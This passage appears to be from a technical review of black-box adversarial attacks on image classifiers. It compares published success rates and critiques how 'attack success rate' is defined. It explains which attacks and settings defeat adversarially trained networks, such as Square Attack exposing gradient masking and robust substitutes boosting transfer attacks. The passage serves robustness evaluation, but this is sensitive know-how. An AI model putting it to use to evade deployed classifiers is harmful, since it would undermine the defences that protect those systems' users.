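| Radius | White-box PGD | Parsimonious | Bandits | NES | Median queries, Parsimonious |
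|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 99.9% | 98.5% | 94.9% | 80.3% | 237 |
| 0.03 | 99.9% | 95.9% | 91.3% | 74.8% | 420 |
| 0.01 | 99.5% | 81.3% | 72.4% | 48.2% | 1,249 |

With perturbations limited to 0.01, PGD fooled the network on 99.5% of images, so almost every image had an adversarial example. The Parsimonious attack failed on 18.7% of images after 10,000 queries, and nearly all of those images must have had adversarial examples that it didn't find. In the formula $S(Q) = p \times G(Q)$, the share of images with an adversarial example, $p$, was at least 0.995, and the share of those on which the attack succeeded, $G(10{,}000)$, was about 0.82.

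In the linear example, shrinking the radius has the same effect as raising the margin, because the number of queries depends on $m/\epsilon$. The table therefore provides a rough check of that example on a real network. If queries grow in proportion to $1/\epsilon$, a median of 237 at 0.05 should become 395 at 0.03 and 1,185 at 0.01. The measured medians were 420 and 1,249, both within 7% of these predictions. The agreement is partly luck, because half of the successes amounts to 49% of all images at 0.05 but only 41% at 0.01, and reaching 49% at the smaller radius would have taken more than 1,249 queries. Still, the linear example predicts the size of the effect about right.

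### An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network

Moon and colleagues also ran NES and Bandits on the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network where their own attack had slightly outperformed 20-step PGD (47.2%). All three black-box attacks used the same 1,000 correctly classified images, a radius of 8/255 and a budget of 20,000 queries.

| Attack | Success rate | Median queries per success | Mean queries per success | Mean queries on images that NES fooled |
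|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 29.5% | 900 | 2,872 | 2,872 |
| Bandits | 38.6% | 459 | 1,877 | 520 |
| Parsimonious | 48.0% | 356 | 1,261 | 247 |

Poor tuning is unlikely to explain why NES and Bandits did worse. Moon and colleagues ran a grid search for each method on this task, and the values they list give 135 combinations for each.

Half of the Parsimonious attack's successes came within 356 queries, so its success rate had already reached 24% after less than 2% of the budget. The rest of the budget added another 24 percentage points. The mean was 1,261 queries, and it would have been higher if more than about 11% of the successes had taken over 10,000 queries each. The second half of the budget therefore added at most 5.4 percentage points, so the success rate at 10,000 queries was at least 42.6%.

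The last column helps separate easy images from hard ones. If the Parsimonious attack succeeded on all 295 images on which NES succeeded, which is likely but not certain, it averaged 247 queries on those images and about 2,900 on its other 185 successes. The same calculation for Bandits gives 520 queries for the images on which NES succeeded and about 6,300 for the other 91. A better attack needs fewer queries on the easy images and spends most of its queries on images where a weaker attack fails.

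This pattern is expected if adversarial training leaves images with widely varying margins. A gain of a few percentage points in the second half of the budget could mean a plateau or a slow climb, so the pattern doesn't show where the curve would have ended. It would help to know how many images were fooled by only one of the two attacks, PGD or Parsimonious. If there were many, the similar totals would be a coincidence.

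### MNIST networks and a change of norm

Andriushchenko and colleagues used the largest query budget in these experiments, a million queries per digit, against adversarially trained MNIST networks at an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 0.3. With that budget, their attack came close to the best white-box result on one network and beat it on the other.

Andriushchenko and colleagues also tested attacks using a norm that the defender hadn't trained for. They took the network that Mądry's group had trained against $\ell_\infty$ perturbations and attacked it under $\ell_2$ limits of 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0. They gave each black-box attack a budget of 10,000 queries and ran Square Attack once. The table gives robust accuracy, so lower numbers mean a more successful attack.

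| Attack | $\ell_2$ limit 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 1 start | 79.6% | 69.2% | 57.6% |
| PGD, 10 starts | 67.4% | 51.3% | 29.8% |
| PGD, 100 starts | 59.8% | 36.0% | 12.7% |
| SignHunter | 95.9% | 94.9% | 93.8% |
| SimBA | 87.6% | 75.8% | 58.1% |
| Bandits | 80.1% | 32.4% | 12.5% |
| Square Attack | 16.7% | 2.4% | 0.6% |

At a limit of 2.0, PGD with 100 random starts left the network with 59.8% accuracy, while Square Attack left it with 16.7%. PGD therefore missed existing adversarial examples for at least 43% of the test digits despite having access to the weights, which is a case of gradient masking. PGD's steady improvement from 1 start to 10 to 100 is another sign of it. When gradients are useful, most starts should lead to similar results, as they did in the experiments of Mądry and colleagues with the $\ell_\infty$ norm.

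A likely reason is that $\ell_\infty$ training at 0.3 trains the network to ignore any change of up to 0.3 in a pixel. An $\ell_2$ perturbation of size 2.0, spread evenly over the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit, changes each pixel by only about 0.07. To fool the network, the attacker has to concentrate the change, for example by shifting 16 pixels by 0.5 each. The gradient at the original image describes the effect of tiny changes, so it may give little indication of which 16 pixels to pick. The $\ell_2$ version of Square Attack tries concentrated changes directly by removing the perturbation from one square window and using the freed allowance to strengthen the perturbation in another.

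SignHunter did worst, but for a different reason. Its $\ell_2$ version tests only perturbations that change every pixel by the same amount, which is 0.07 at a limit of 2.0 and 0.11 at a limit of 3.0. The network had been trained to withstand changes of 0.3 per pixel, so every perturbation SignHunter could try was well inside the region where the defence works. More queries would hardly have helped, because SignHunter never tests the kind of example that Square Attack found.

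Bandits relies on estimated gradients, and how it compares with PGD depends on the limit. At 2.0 it was about as effective as PGD with a single start, and at 3.0 it matched PGD with 100 starts. Anyone who used Bandits as the black-box check at 2.0 would have seen 80.1%, against 59.8% for PGD, and no sign of masking.

Andriushchenko and colleagues observed the same problem in clean logit pairing and logit squeezing, two defences that need less computation than adversarial training. Instead of training the network on adversarial examples, they discourage it from giving very different or very large class scores. On an MNIST network with logit squeezing, at an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 0.3, one start of PGD left 70.6% accuracy and 10,000 starts left 5.0%. A single run of Square Attack with 20,000 queries left 2.6%, while Bandits left 37.3% and SignHunter 65.7%. On a CIFAR-10 network with the same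 defence, at 16/255, Square Attack left 7.2% accuracy, compared with 27.0% for one start of PGD and 1.7% for 100 starts.

In both settings, which black-box attack was used mattered more than whether the attacker had black-box or white-box access. Later work took this into account, and AutoAttack, which became the standard suite for testing robustness, includes Square Attack alongside its white-box methods. According to Andriushchenko and colleagues, Square Attack beat the white-box methods in the suite on all nine MNIST networks in its original evaluation.

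### Adversarially trained ImageNet networks

In 2019, Moon's and Andriushchenko's groups tested adversarially trained networks that were small by current standards. More recently, Djilani and colleagues tested much larger networks, choosing nine robust targets from the RobustBench leaderboard for ImageNet. The weakest is a ResNet-18 from 2020 with a robust accuracy of 25.32%, and the strongest is Swin-L, a large transformer network from 2024 with 59.56%. They ran untargeted attacks on 5,000 validation images at a radius of 4/255, using three random seeds.

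The first version of the paper tested eleven attacks, all of which relied on substitute models. Each succeeded on fewer than 4% of the images against an adversarially trained ResNet-50, and the paper concluded that black-box attacks fail on such a network. A revised version, which cites work from 2025, adds Square Attack and SignFlip, neither of which needs a substitute. SignFlip is a decision-based attack that flips the signs of randomly chosen entries in the perturbation. Square Attack succeeded on 16.05% of the images, about 4.5 times as many as the best of the earlier eleven. The original conclusion was too broad because the first version tested only attacks that rely on normally trained substitutes.

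The two strongest attacks in the first version combine substitute models with queries to the target. BASES runs PGD against a weighted combination of ten substitutes and uses the target's outputs to adjust the weights. TREMBA trains a generator on substitutes to produce perturbations from a short list of numbers, then searches over those numbers with NES. The budgets for the four query attacks differ widely.

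| Attack | Queries to the target per image | Success on normally trained ResNet-50 | Success on adversarially trained ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BASES | 20 rounds of feedback | 81.08% | 2.83% |
| TREMBA | about 4,000 | 89.56% | 3.56% |
| SignFlip (labels only) | 1,000 | at most 40% | 4.29% |
| Square Attack | 1,000 | unclear | 16.05% |

AutoAttack, with access to the weights, succeeded on 43.84% of the images for the adversarially trained ResNet-50.

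Square Attack's success rate on the normal network is unclear because Djilani and colleagues report 79% for two different settings. Their summary of the ResNet-50 experiment describes a drop from 79.04% on the normal network to 16.06% on the robust one. The 16.06% matches the result at 4/255, so the 79.04% presumably belongs to that radius too. Elsewhere, in a passage about the gap between the two networks narrowing, they say Square Attack reaches 79% at 16/255 with twice the queries. If that rate is for the robust network, it conflicts with their statement that only TREMBA rises above 30% there. The paper's tables don't show which setting is correct, so it is better not to use this paper to calculate how much adversarial training reduced Square Attack's success.

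The results for the other targets are clearer. The next table covers three networks with standard adversarial training and four with a newer training method that adds heavy data augmentation, large-scale pretraining and other refinements.

| Target | Recipe | AutoAttack | Square Attack | Square as a share of AutoAttack | SignFlip | TREMBA | BASES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | standard | 50.53% | 20.58% | 41% | 4.60% | 4.06% | 2.36% |
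| ResNet-50 | standard | 43.84% | 16.05% | 37% | 4.29% | 3.56% | 2.83% |
| WideResNet-50-2 | standard | 42.87% | 15.09% | 35% | 3.79% | 3.22% | 2.35% |
| ConvNeXt-B | newer | 28.01% | 8.90% | 32% | 1.63% | 1.34% | 1.38% |
| Swin-B | newer | 27.14% | 8.71% | 32% | 1.28% | 1.14% | 0.96% |
| ConvNeXt-L | newer | 25.95% | 8.56% | 33% | 1.42% | 1.47% | 1.16% |
| Swin-L | newer | 25.98% | 8.65% | 33% | 1.65% | 1.25% | 1.26% |

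Square Attack's success rate fell by almost half between the ResNet-50 and Swin-L, from 16.05% to 8.65%. AutoAttack's also fell, from 43.84% to 25.98%. If the two rates count the same images, and if AutoAttack's rate is close to $p$, then Square Attack found 37% of the attackable images on the ResNet-50 and 33% on Swin-L. Most of its decline therefore came from Swin-L having fewer attackable images, and only a little from a slower search. This split is approximate because AutoAttack gives only a lower bound on $p$.

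The table also compares Square Attack, which uses the model's scores, with SignFlip, which uses only its labels. With the same budget of 1,000 queries, Square Attack succeeded 3.7 times as often on the ResNet-50 and 5.2 times as often on Swin-L. The two attacks also search differently, so access to scores may not account for the whole gap.

The remaining two of the nine targets are a smaller transformer and an ensemble that mixes a robust Swin-L with a normally trained ConvNeXt. The ensemble ranks second on the leaderboard, and AutoAttack succeeds on only 25.48% of its images. But BASES fooled the ensemble on 4.77% of images, nearly four times its success rate against Swin-L alone. Djilani and colleagues suggest that perturbations from normally trained substitutes exploit the ensemble's normally trained ConvNeXt. If so, a model can score well against white-box attacks and still have a weakness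 to transfer attacks.

### Whether more queries help

Djilani and colleagues conclude that raising the number of queries has a "negligible impact" on robust networks. They base this on a test that doubled the query budgets of BASES and TREMBA against the adversarially trained ResNet-50. The success rate of BASES rose from 13.76% to 14.05%, and that of TREMBA from 32.67% to 37.79%. These rates are far above those in the previous tables because this test used a radius of 16/255, four times as large.

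"Negligible" is a fair description for BASES, which gained between 0 and 0.3 percentage points on the nine robust networks. Doubling TREMBA's queries, however, raised its success by 3.8 to 5.7 percentage points on all nine, and the relative gain was largest on some of the most robust networks. On Swin-L, for example, success rose from 16.41% to 20.46%, an increase of about a quarter. Gains of this size on 5,000 images, repeated on nine networks, are not noise. They show that the success curve was still rising, though they may not matter much to a defender who wants to know whether the network will collapse.

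In a second test, at the original radius of 4/255, Djilani and colleagues quadrupled the budgets of both attacks to rule out a shortage of queries as the reason for the low success rates. They raised TREMBA's search rounds from 200 to 800, which increased its queries per image from about 4,000 to about 16,000. Its success rate rose by almost half but stayed low, going from 3.56% to 5.24%. For BASES, they raised the number of PGD steps on the substitute models from 10 to 40, and its success rate fell slightly, from 2.83% to 2.56%. The extra steps take more computation but no more queries to the target, so the BASES result doesn't test the query budget.

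Running a transfer attack for more steps on a poorly matched substitute can make it less successful. Djilani and colleagues also gave the pure transfer attacks up to five times as many steps at 16/255. Most gained one to three percentage points on the adversarially trained ResNet-50, but several became less successful on Swin-L. Admix, which blends in parts of other images while computing the perturbation, dropped from 5.12% to 4.43% there. A plausible explanation is that the extra steps fit the perturbation more closely to the substitute, making it less effective against a target with different weaknesses.

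The radius affected success much more than the number of queries did. TREMBA's success on the adversarially trained ResNet-50 was 3.56% at 4/255, 9.52% at 8/255 and 32.67% at 16/255. Doubling the radius from 8/255 to 16/255 raised success by 23 percentage points, while doubling the queries at 16/255 raised it by 5. Unlike a larger query budget, a larger radius makes more images attackable.

A general rule is hard to draw from BASES and TREMBA because neither attack can search all permitted perturbations. BASES can adjust only the weights of ten substitutes, which limits it to a small family of perturbations, and more queries won't help if none of these fools the target. TREMBA is less restricted, but its generator was trained using normally trained networks. Square Attack has the least restricted search of the query attacks in the study and the highest success on every robust network in the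 table above. It would be the natural attack to test with larger budgets, but the reported budget tests for 4/255 don't include it.

### Substitutes that resemble the target

If the substitute models restrict the search, changing them should help more than adding queries. Djilani and colleagues tested this by using adversarially trained substitutes. For BASES and TREMBA, they added a robust Swin-B to the existing substitutes. For the transfer attacks, they replaced the normal WideResNet with a robust one of the same design.

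BASES's success on Swin-L rose from 1.26% to 12.55%. With 20 rounds of feedback, it succeeded more often than Square Attack did with 1,000 queries (8.65%). Swin-B and Swin-L come from the same research group and share a training recipe, which favoured the attacker. But BASES also improved from 2.36% to 11.95% on the robust ResNet-18, which has a different design, recipe and makers. The advantage seems to come mainly from using a robust substitute, with close similarity between the models adding little.

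The average gain across all attacks and robust targets was 6.42 percentage points. GHOST, a transfer attack that creates many variants of one substitute by randomly altering its internal connections, went from 0.53% to 8.16% on Swin-L. LGV barely improved, from 1.10% to 1.57%. Before attacking, LGV trains the substitute further on normal data at a high learning rate, which destroyed the robustness the attacker wanted to exploit. Djilani and colleagues measured robust accuracies of 0% for the LGV variants and 51.54% on average for the GHOST variants of the same starting network.

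On 1,000 images, the gradients of robust targets were more similar to those of robust substitutes than to those of normal ones, even when the networks differed greatly in design and size. This supports the idea that adversarial training removes the weaknesses that normal networks share and leaves different ones that robust networks share.

The attacker has to know whether the target was adversarially trained, though. Against a normally trained ResNet-50, using the robust substitute cut BASES's success rate from 81.08% to 17.94%, and success fell by an average of 35 percentage points across attacks. An attacker who can query the target might find out by trying both kinds of perturbation on a few images, which should take few queries compared with a full search.

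### Why the ImageNet results fall short of white-box attacks

Moon and colleagues' attack matched white-box PGD on the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, but Square Attack reached only 37% of AutoAttack's success rate on the adversarially trained ImageNet ResNet-50. The different baselines explain part of this gap, since AutoAttack is a stronger test than 20-step PGD and includes Square Attack, but the gap is too wide for them to explain most of it.

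The obvious difference between the two comparisons is the query budget, which was 20,000 on CIFAR-10 and 1,000 on ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 averages from Moon and colleagues give only a loose estimate of the success rate after 1,000 queries, between 24% and 46.5%. At the low end, the black-box attack would have reached about half of PGD's success rate, not far from the 37% in the ImageNet comparison. At the high end, the budget would explain almost none of the difference in results.

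Their results on Inception v3 at a radius of 0.01 are more informative because they concern ImageNet and a small radius. The Parsimonious attack fooled the network on 41% of images after 1,249 queries and 81.3% after 10,000, while PGD, a white-box attack, fooled it on 99.5%. So a black-box attack on ImageNet can succeed less than half as often as a white-box one at around 1,000 queries and then close most of the gap by 10,000. This network was normally trained, and nearly every image was attackable.

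If Square Attack's curve on the adversarially trained ResNet-50 had the same shape, 10,000 queries would take it into the thirties. This guess may be too high. On normal networks, Square Attack needs far fewer queries than the Parsimonious attack, and 4/255 is a larger radius than 0.01. Both differences should have brought it closer to the white-box result by 1,000 queries, yet it had reached a slightly smaller share of that result. Adversarial training therefore probably slows the search as well as reducing the number of attackable images.

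Input size may also contribute. An ImageNet picture of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, 49 times as many as a CIFAR-10 image. In the linear example with independent signs, the attack would take 49 times as many queries. Real attacks avoid most of these extra queries by starting with large patches. The Parsimonious attack's successes took a median of 237 queries on the normal Inception v3 at a radius of 0.05, fewer than the 356 on the robust CIFAR-10 network, even though Inception v3 uses images larger than 224 × 224. Size is likely to matter more when large patches aren't enough. An image with a margin close to the attacker's limit requires most of the signs to be right, so the search has to continue at a finer scale, where a large image has many more patches to test. Adversarial training and small radii both produce more such images.

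The settings for Square Attack may also have weakened it. Djilani and colleagues started with squares covering 80% of the image, whereas Andriushchenko and colleagues used 5% on ImageNet. If the area halves eight times, as in the original schedule, the squares in an image 224 pixels wide shrink from 200 pixels a side to about 13. With the original settings, they would have shrunk to 3. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that the starting size made little difference on a normally trained ResNet-50, but they tried nothing above 40%, and large patches work unusually well on normal networks. Their test therefore doesn't establish how much the smaller squares would matter on a robust network.

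The schedule also scales with the budget, so the squares shrink ten times as fast with 1,000 queries as with 10,000. The 16.05% therefore comes from a search planned for 1,000 queries, and a longer search would probably have a different result after its first 1,000. To draw a valid success curve for Square Attack, an experimenter would have to either keep one schedule and record when each success occurs, or run the attack separately for each budget and say so.

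The attacks seem to have fallen short for different reasons. BASES failed because its substitute models were poorly matched to the target. Its success rate barely rose with extra queries but rose greatly with one robust substitute. TREMBA improved with both more queries and a robust substitute. The best-supported explanation for Square Attack's low success is its small query budget, though slower progress on robust networks and the use of large squares probably contributed. Running Square Attack on the same ResNet-50 at 4/255, with small final squares and budgets of 10,000 and 100,000 queries, would separate these explanations. If success stayed near 16%, the search itself would be the cause, because AutoAttack has already shown that at least 43.84% of the images can be attacked successfully.

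## Which inputs and which perturbations a success rate counts

Papers on adversarial examples use "attack success rate" for several quantities. Some of these are nearly equal for a normally trained model under a strong attack, because the model gets almost everything wrong, but they can differ by 20 percentage points for an adversarially trained model.

### Three rates with one name

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, in *RobustBench*, give a small example that shows the difference. They attacked a robust CIFAR-10 network on 50 test images at a radius of 8/255, using two of the attacks from AutoAttack. The network classified 46 of the images correctly to begin with. One attack fooled it on 19 of those 46 and the other on one of the remaining 27, which left 26 correct. An experimenter could report any of these success rates:

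| Rate | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Total error rate | Wrong answers under attack, out of all images | 24 of 50, or 48% |
| New-error rate | Correct answers that the attack turned into wrong ones, out of the images classified correctly at first | 20 of 46, or 43.5% |
| Changed-prediction rate | Images whose predicted class changed, out of all images | 20 of 50, or 40% |

The total error rate includes four images that the network misclassified without any attack. AutoAttack skips these images, which keeps the changed-prediction rate at 40%. An attack that also perturbed them could have moved some from one wrong class to another, raising the rate to as much as 48%.

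Let $A$ be the clean accuracy, $R$ the robust accuracy (the share of all test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under attack), and $h$ the share of initially misclassified inputs whose predicted class the attack changes. Then

$$\text{total error} = 1 - R, \qquad \text{new errors} = 1 - \frac{R}{A}, \qquad \text{changed predictions} = (A - R) + (1 - A)\,h .$$

If the clean accuracy is 100%, all three rates are equal. Otherwise, converting one into another requires $A$, and converting to or from the changed-prediction rate also requires $h$, which papers rarely give.

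Most black-box papers discussed so far use the new-error rate, and the success curve $S(Q)$ does too. Guo and colleagues attacked only correctly classified images "to avoid artificially inflating the success rate", and Moon and colleagues selected their images the same way. Recent papers in other areas still calculate the rate differently. *SoundBreak* (2026), on audio attacks against models that also take video and text, and *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) both exclude inputs that the model already gets wrong. *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification* (2025), on networks that recognise a radio transmitter by its signal, divides all errors by all test signals and also calls the result a success rate.

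A rate's name also doesn't reliably show what it counts. *SAIPAS* (2025), on attacks against radar image recognition, uses "fooling rate", "attack success rate" and "error rate" as names for the new-error rate. Its main results average that rate over classes, so a class with few images counts as much as a class with many.

### A ResNet-50 with two different success rates

Djilani and colleagues give the formula for the changed-prediction rate. They chose a success rate over robust accuracy because robust accuracy depends on the model's accuracy on clean images. Their adversarially trained ResNet-50 has a robust accuracy of 34.96%, so its total error rate is 65.04%, but they report an AutoAttack success rate of 43.84%.

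If the 43.84% is a new-error rate, the clean accuracy must be $34.96 / (1 - 0.4384)$, or about 62.3%. Croce and colleagues list 64.02% for this network, and *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2020), which introduced the network, gives 63.86%. Both are close to the calculated value but don't match it exactly. The same check works for the other six networks for which Djilani and colleagues tabulate AutoAttack's success. The accuracies below come from Croce and colleagues.

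| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Total error rate | New-error rate | AutoAttack success in Djilani and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 52.92% | 25.32% | 74.7% | 52.2% | 50.53% |
| ResNet-50 | 64.02% | 34.96% | 65.0% | 45.4% | 43.84% |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 68.46% | 38.14% | 61.9% | 44.3% | 42.87% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 76.02% | 55.82% | 44.2% | 26.6% | 28.01% |
| Swin-B | 76.16% | 56.16% | 43.8% | 26.3% | 27.14% |
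| ConvNeXt-L | 78.02% | 58.48% | 41.5% | 25.0% | 25.95% |
| Swin-L | 78.92% | 59.56% | 40.4% | 24.5% | 25.98% |

The new-error rate is within 1.7 points of the reported figure on every row, while the total error rate is 14 to 24 points too high. The match is worse for the ensemble of a robust and a normal network (25.48% reported, 28.2% calculated). Croce and colleagues warn that clean accuracy varies slightly with software versions, but that probably doesn't explain gaps of this size. Djilani and colleagues say they used the same images as the leaderboard. The remaining differences are unexplained.

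The printed formula could also produce these figures. For the ResNet-50, it gives 43.84% if AutoAttack changed the predicted class on 41% of the images the model already misclassified. This seems less likely, partly because AutoAttack normally doesn't attack such images. Misclassified images also tend to be close to a border between classes. Since the attack succeeded on about 45% of the correctly classified images, it should have changed the class of more than 41% of the misclassified ones if it included them.

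Djilani and colleagues report success rates of up to 99.97% on their normal ResNet-50, so they can't have used a version of the printed formula that leaves misclassified images unchanged. Under that version, the success rate can't exceed the clean accuracy, which is 76.52% for the normal ResNet-50 on the leaderboard.

The uncertainty affects how to read their black-box results. Square Attack's 16.05% on the robust ResNet-50 is 37% of AutoAttack's rate if both are percentages of the correctly classified images. If the 16.05% is instead new errors divided by all images, Square Attack would have succeeded on about 25% of the correctly classified images, which is about 55% of AutoAttack's rate. The 37% is the better estimate, but the paper could have removed the doubt by stating which images it counted.

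Under attack, Swin-B classifies 56.16% of all images correctly, and the ResNet-50 classifies 34.96%. But Swin-B's total error rate in the table, 43.84%, is the same number that Djilani and colleagues report as the success rate for the ResNet-50. A reader who found the two figures in different papers, both labelled "attack success rate", might conclude that the networks are equally robust.

### Why the choice matters more for robust models

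The total error rate exceeds the new-error rate by

$$\frac{R\,(1 - A)}{A} .$$

The success rates by total errors and by new errors are equal when an attack drives robust accuracy $R$ to zero, whatever the clean accuracy $A$. AutoAttack does this to the normal ResNet-50 at 4/255, so both rates are 100%. The robust ResNet-50 has a higher $R$ and a lower $A$, and both increase the difference between the rates, to 19.6 points. Adversarial training therefore appears to reduce AutoAttack's success more when only new errors are counted (from 100% to 45.4%) than when all errors are counted (from 100% to 65.0%).

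The choice matters even more with weak attacks. TREMBA's published success rates are 89.56% on the normal ResNet-50 and 3.56% on the robust one, a ratio of 25 to 1. If those rates count new errors, combining them with the leaderboard's clean accuracies gives total error rates of about 92% and 38%, a ratio of only 2.4 to 1. Almost all of the 38% comes from images that the robust network gets wrong without an attack.

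An attack that returned every image unchanged would have a total error rate of 23.5% on the normal ResNet-50 and 36.0% on the robust one, so the robust network would look easier to attack. This baseline rises with the radius used in training. *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* reports that the clean accuracy of a ResNet-50 falls from 73.73% with training at 0.5/255 to 54.53% at 8/255, which raises the baseline from about 26% to 45%. A ResNet-18 trained at 8/255 has a clean accuracy of 42.11%, so its baseline is about 58%.

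*SoK* (2024), which proposes a framework for comparing attackers with different knowledge, makes the same objection that the usual success rate is higher for attacks on models that already perform poorly. It proposes measuring the success of unaltered inputs as a baseline and scoring each attack against it, so an attack that does worse than unaltered inputs gets a negative score.

Someone who runs a classifier and wants to know how often it will be wrong under attack needs the total error rate, which includes errors the model would make without an attack. The new-error rate is better for studying how well an attack searches, because an image that the model already gets wrong requires no search.

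The new-error rates of two models are hard to compare because each rate covers only the images that its own model classifies correctly. The normal ResNet-50 classifies 76.52% of the images correctly and the robust one 64.02%, so at least 16% of the images counted in the normal network's rate are left out of the robust network's. The share is higher if the robust network gets some images right that the normal one gets wrong. The images that only the normal network classifies correctly are probably harder than average, so leaving them out would make the robust network look somewhat better than it would on a shared set.

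### The radius

The usual radius on ImageNet is 12.75 brightness levels for normal networks and 4 for robust ones. A classic result on a normal network and a recent one on a robust network therefore often differ in radius as well as training.

When Moon and colleagues shrank the radius from 0.05 to 0.01 in tests on the normal Inception v3, their attack's success rate fell from 98.5% to 81.3%, a twelvefold rise in failures without any adversarial training. Interpolating between their results gives a success rate of roughly 85% to 90% at a radius of 4/255 (about 0.016). Anyone who compared a robust network's result at 4/255 with the 98.5% would therefore credit adversarial training with about ten points that are due to the smaller radius. With NES, the error would be about 20 points.

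The radius is also one of several differences behind the gap between that 98.5% and the same attack's 48.0% on an adversarially trained network. Both figures are new-error rates for untargeted attacks, but otherwise the experiments have little in common:

| | Normal network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 98.5% | 48.0% |
| Data | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 |
| Architecture | Inception v3 | Wide ResNet |
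| Radius | 12.75 levels | 8 levels |
| Query budget | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Images attacked | 10,000 | 1,000 |

The radius alone probably explains little of this gap. On Inception v3, reducing the radius from 12.75 levels to 7.65 lowered the attack's success rate by only 2.6 points. The larger query budget should have helped the attack on the robust network, so it can't explain the lower success rate there. These two experiments are not enough to work out the effects of the data and the architecture.

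Adversarial training very likely accounts for much of the gap. Croce and colleagues list a normally trained CIFAR-10 network whose robust accuracy at 8/255 is 0.00%, so every image it classifies correctly has an adversarial example. Measuring the effect of adversarial training would require attacking a normally trained Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with 20,000 queries.

Using the same radius for both models removes the confound, but the measured effect of adversarial training still depends on the radius. At 4/255, TREMBA succeeded 25 times as often on the normal ResNet-50 as on the robust one. At 16/255, it succeeded 99.84% of the time on the normal network and 32.67% on the robust one, so the ratio fell to about 3. Success on the normal network was already close to 100%, while the perturbations applied to the robust network were four times as large as those used in its training. A claim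 that adversarial training makes attacks "25 times less successful" therefore can't be interpreted without the radius.

### What the attack has to achieve

Some papers don't limit the radius at all. Mahmood and Rathbun (2021), in *Back in Black*, surveyed 20 black-box attacks and found that the papers introducing them had used different conditions for success. They describe each definition by three switches, $[w_c, w_q, w_\epsilon]$, each set to 1 if the paper enforces the condition and 0 if it doesn't:

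- $w_c$: the model must give a wrong class (or the chosen class, in a targeted attack).
- $w_q$: the attacker must stay within a fixed query budget.
- $w_\epsilon$: the perturbation must stay within a fixed distance.

The success rate is then the share of correctly classified inputs for which the attack meets every condition the evaluation imposes. By their classification, only two of the 20 papers imposed all three conditions. Nine required a wrong class within a fixed distance but set no query budget, and six required only a wrong class.

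The survey's main example is a pair of untargeted attacks on Inception v3 whose success rates can't be used to tell which is better at finding small perturbations. Square Attack has a reported success rate of 92.2%, and ZO-ADMM, another score-based attack, has 100%. But Square Attack had to keep each perturbation within an $\ell_2$ distance of 5, while any misclassified image counted as a success for ZO-ADMM, whatever the distance. (The survey's results table gives ZO-ADMM 98%, which doesn't affect the argument.)

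Without a distance limit, the attackable fraction $p$ is 100% for practically any model, because the attacker can replace the whole picture. The Boundary Attack starts from an image that the model already misclassifies, so by this definition it succeeds before its search begins. Adversarial training could still make a large difference to the distances, but not to the success rate.

Papers that set no distance limit therefore need to report the size of the perturbations. Guo and colleagues plot the average $\ell_2$ size of SimBA's perturbations alongside its success rate. SimBA has no explicit limit, but an untargeted attack takes at most 10,000 perpendicular steps of length 0.2, so the perturbation's $\ell_2$ size can't exceed $0.2 \times \sqrt{10{,}000} = 20$. That is four times the limit set for Square Attack in Mahmood and Rathbun's example.

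Two of the surveyed papers, on the attacks qFool and GeoDA, report the median distance after a fixed number of queries instead of a success rate. Mahmood and Rathbun object that a median doesn't show how many images the attack fooled. But if the median covers all attacked images and every final image is misclassified, a median of 3 means a 50% success rate at a radius of 3. Calculating the success rate at another radius, such as 2 or 5, would require the distance for each image.

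The switches are a good first check, but two results with identical switches may not be comparable, because the switches only indicate whether a paper set a limit, not its size. Mahmood and Rathbun give the setting $[1, 0, 1]$ to both Square Attack and P-RGF, a score-based attack that also uses a substitute model. On Inception v3 with an $\ell_2$ limit, P-RGF's success rate is 98.1% and Square Attack's is 92.2%, but P-RGF's limit was about 16.4, more than three times Square Attack's limit of 5.

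Some values of the query switch are also doubtful. Mahmood and Rathbun set it to 0 for Square Attack, although Andriushchenko and colleagues stopped their ImageNet attacks after 10,000 queries. If other papers had similar caps, more than two of the 20 enforced all three conditions.

### Targeted attacks

The goal of the attack can change which method looks best. In Moon and colleagues' tests on Inception v3, Bandits had a higher success rate than NES in untargeted attacks (94.9% versus 80.3%) but a lower one in targeted attacks (92.3% versus 99.7%). The targeted test also allowed ten times as many queries, so the goal may not be the only reason for the reversal.

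A targeted success rate also can't be converted into robust accuracy. *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines* (2024) defines the rate as the share of all adversarial examples that the model assigns to the attacker's chosen class. It points out that the rate and the accuracy can both be 0, because the model could always choose some other wrong class. A low targeted rate on a robust model is therefore weak evidence that its answers are still correct.

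Counting all inputs can inflate targeted rates as well. Suppose a test set has ten equally common classes and the attacker always aims for the same one. A model with perfect clean accuracy assigns 10% of the images to that class before the attack starts. Unless the experimenter removes those images, an attack that changes no predictions has a success rate of 10%.

### One run or the best of many

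Mahmood and Rathbun's formula assumes that an attack always gives the same result on the same image, which they acknowledge isn't true of every attack. Square Attack, NES and Bandits all use randomness, so they may fail on an image in one run and succeed in the next. An experimenter can report the success rate from a single run, the average over several runs, or the share of images on which at least one run succeeded. Adding runs can raise that share but never lower it, and it uses more queries per image.

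Djilani and colleagues report averages. Square Attack's 16.05% on the robust ResNet-50 has a standard deviation of 0.21 points across random seeds. This could mean that nearly the same images fail every time, in which case the best of three runs would also be about 16%. If instead every image had an independent 16.05% chance of failing in each run, the best of three would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.1605)^3 \approx 41\% .$$

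The standard deviations support the first explanation. With 5,000 images and independent chances, the success rate should have a standard deviation of about 0.5 points across runs on the ResNet-50 and 0.4 on the most robust networks. The reported standard deviations for the seven robust networks in the table above range from 0.04 to 0.21 points. Three seeds give only a rough estimate for any one network, but all seven values are well below what independent chances would produce. Repeating the same short attack would probably add a few points at most, because most images that survive one run would survive the next.

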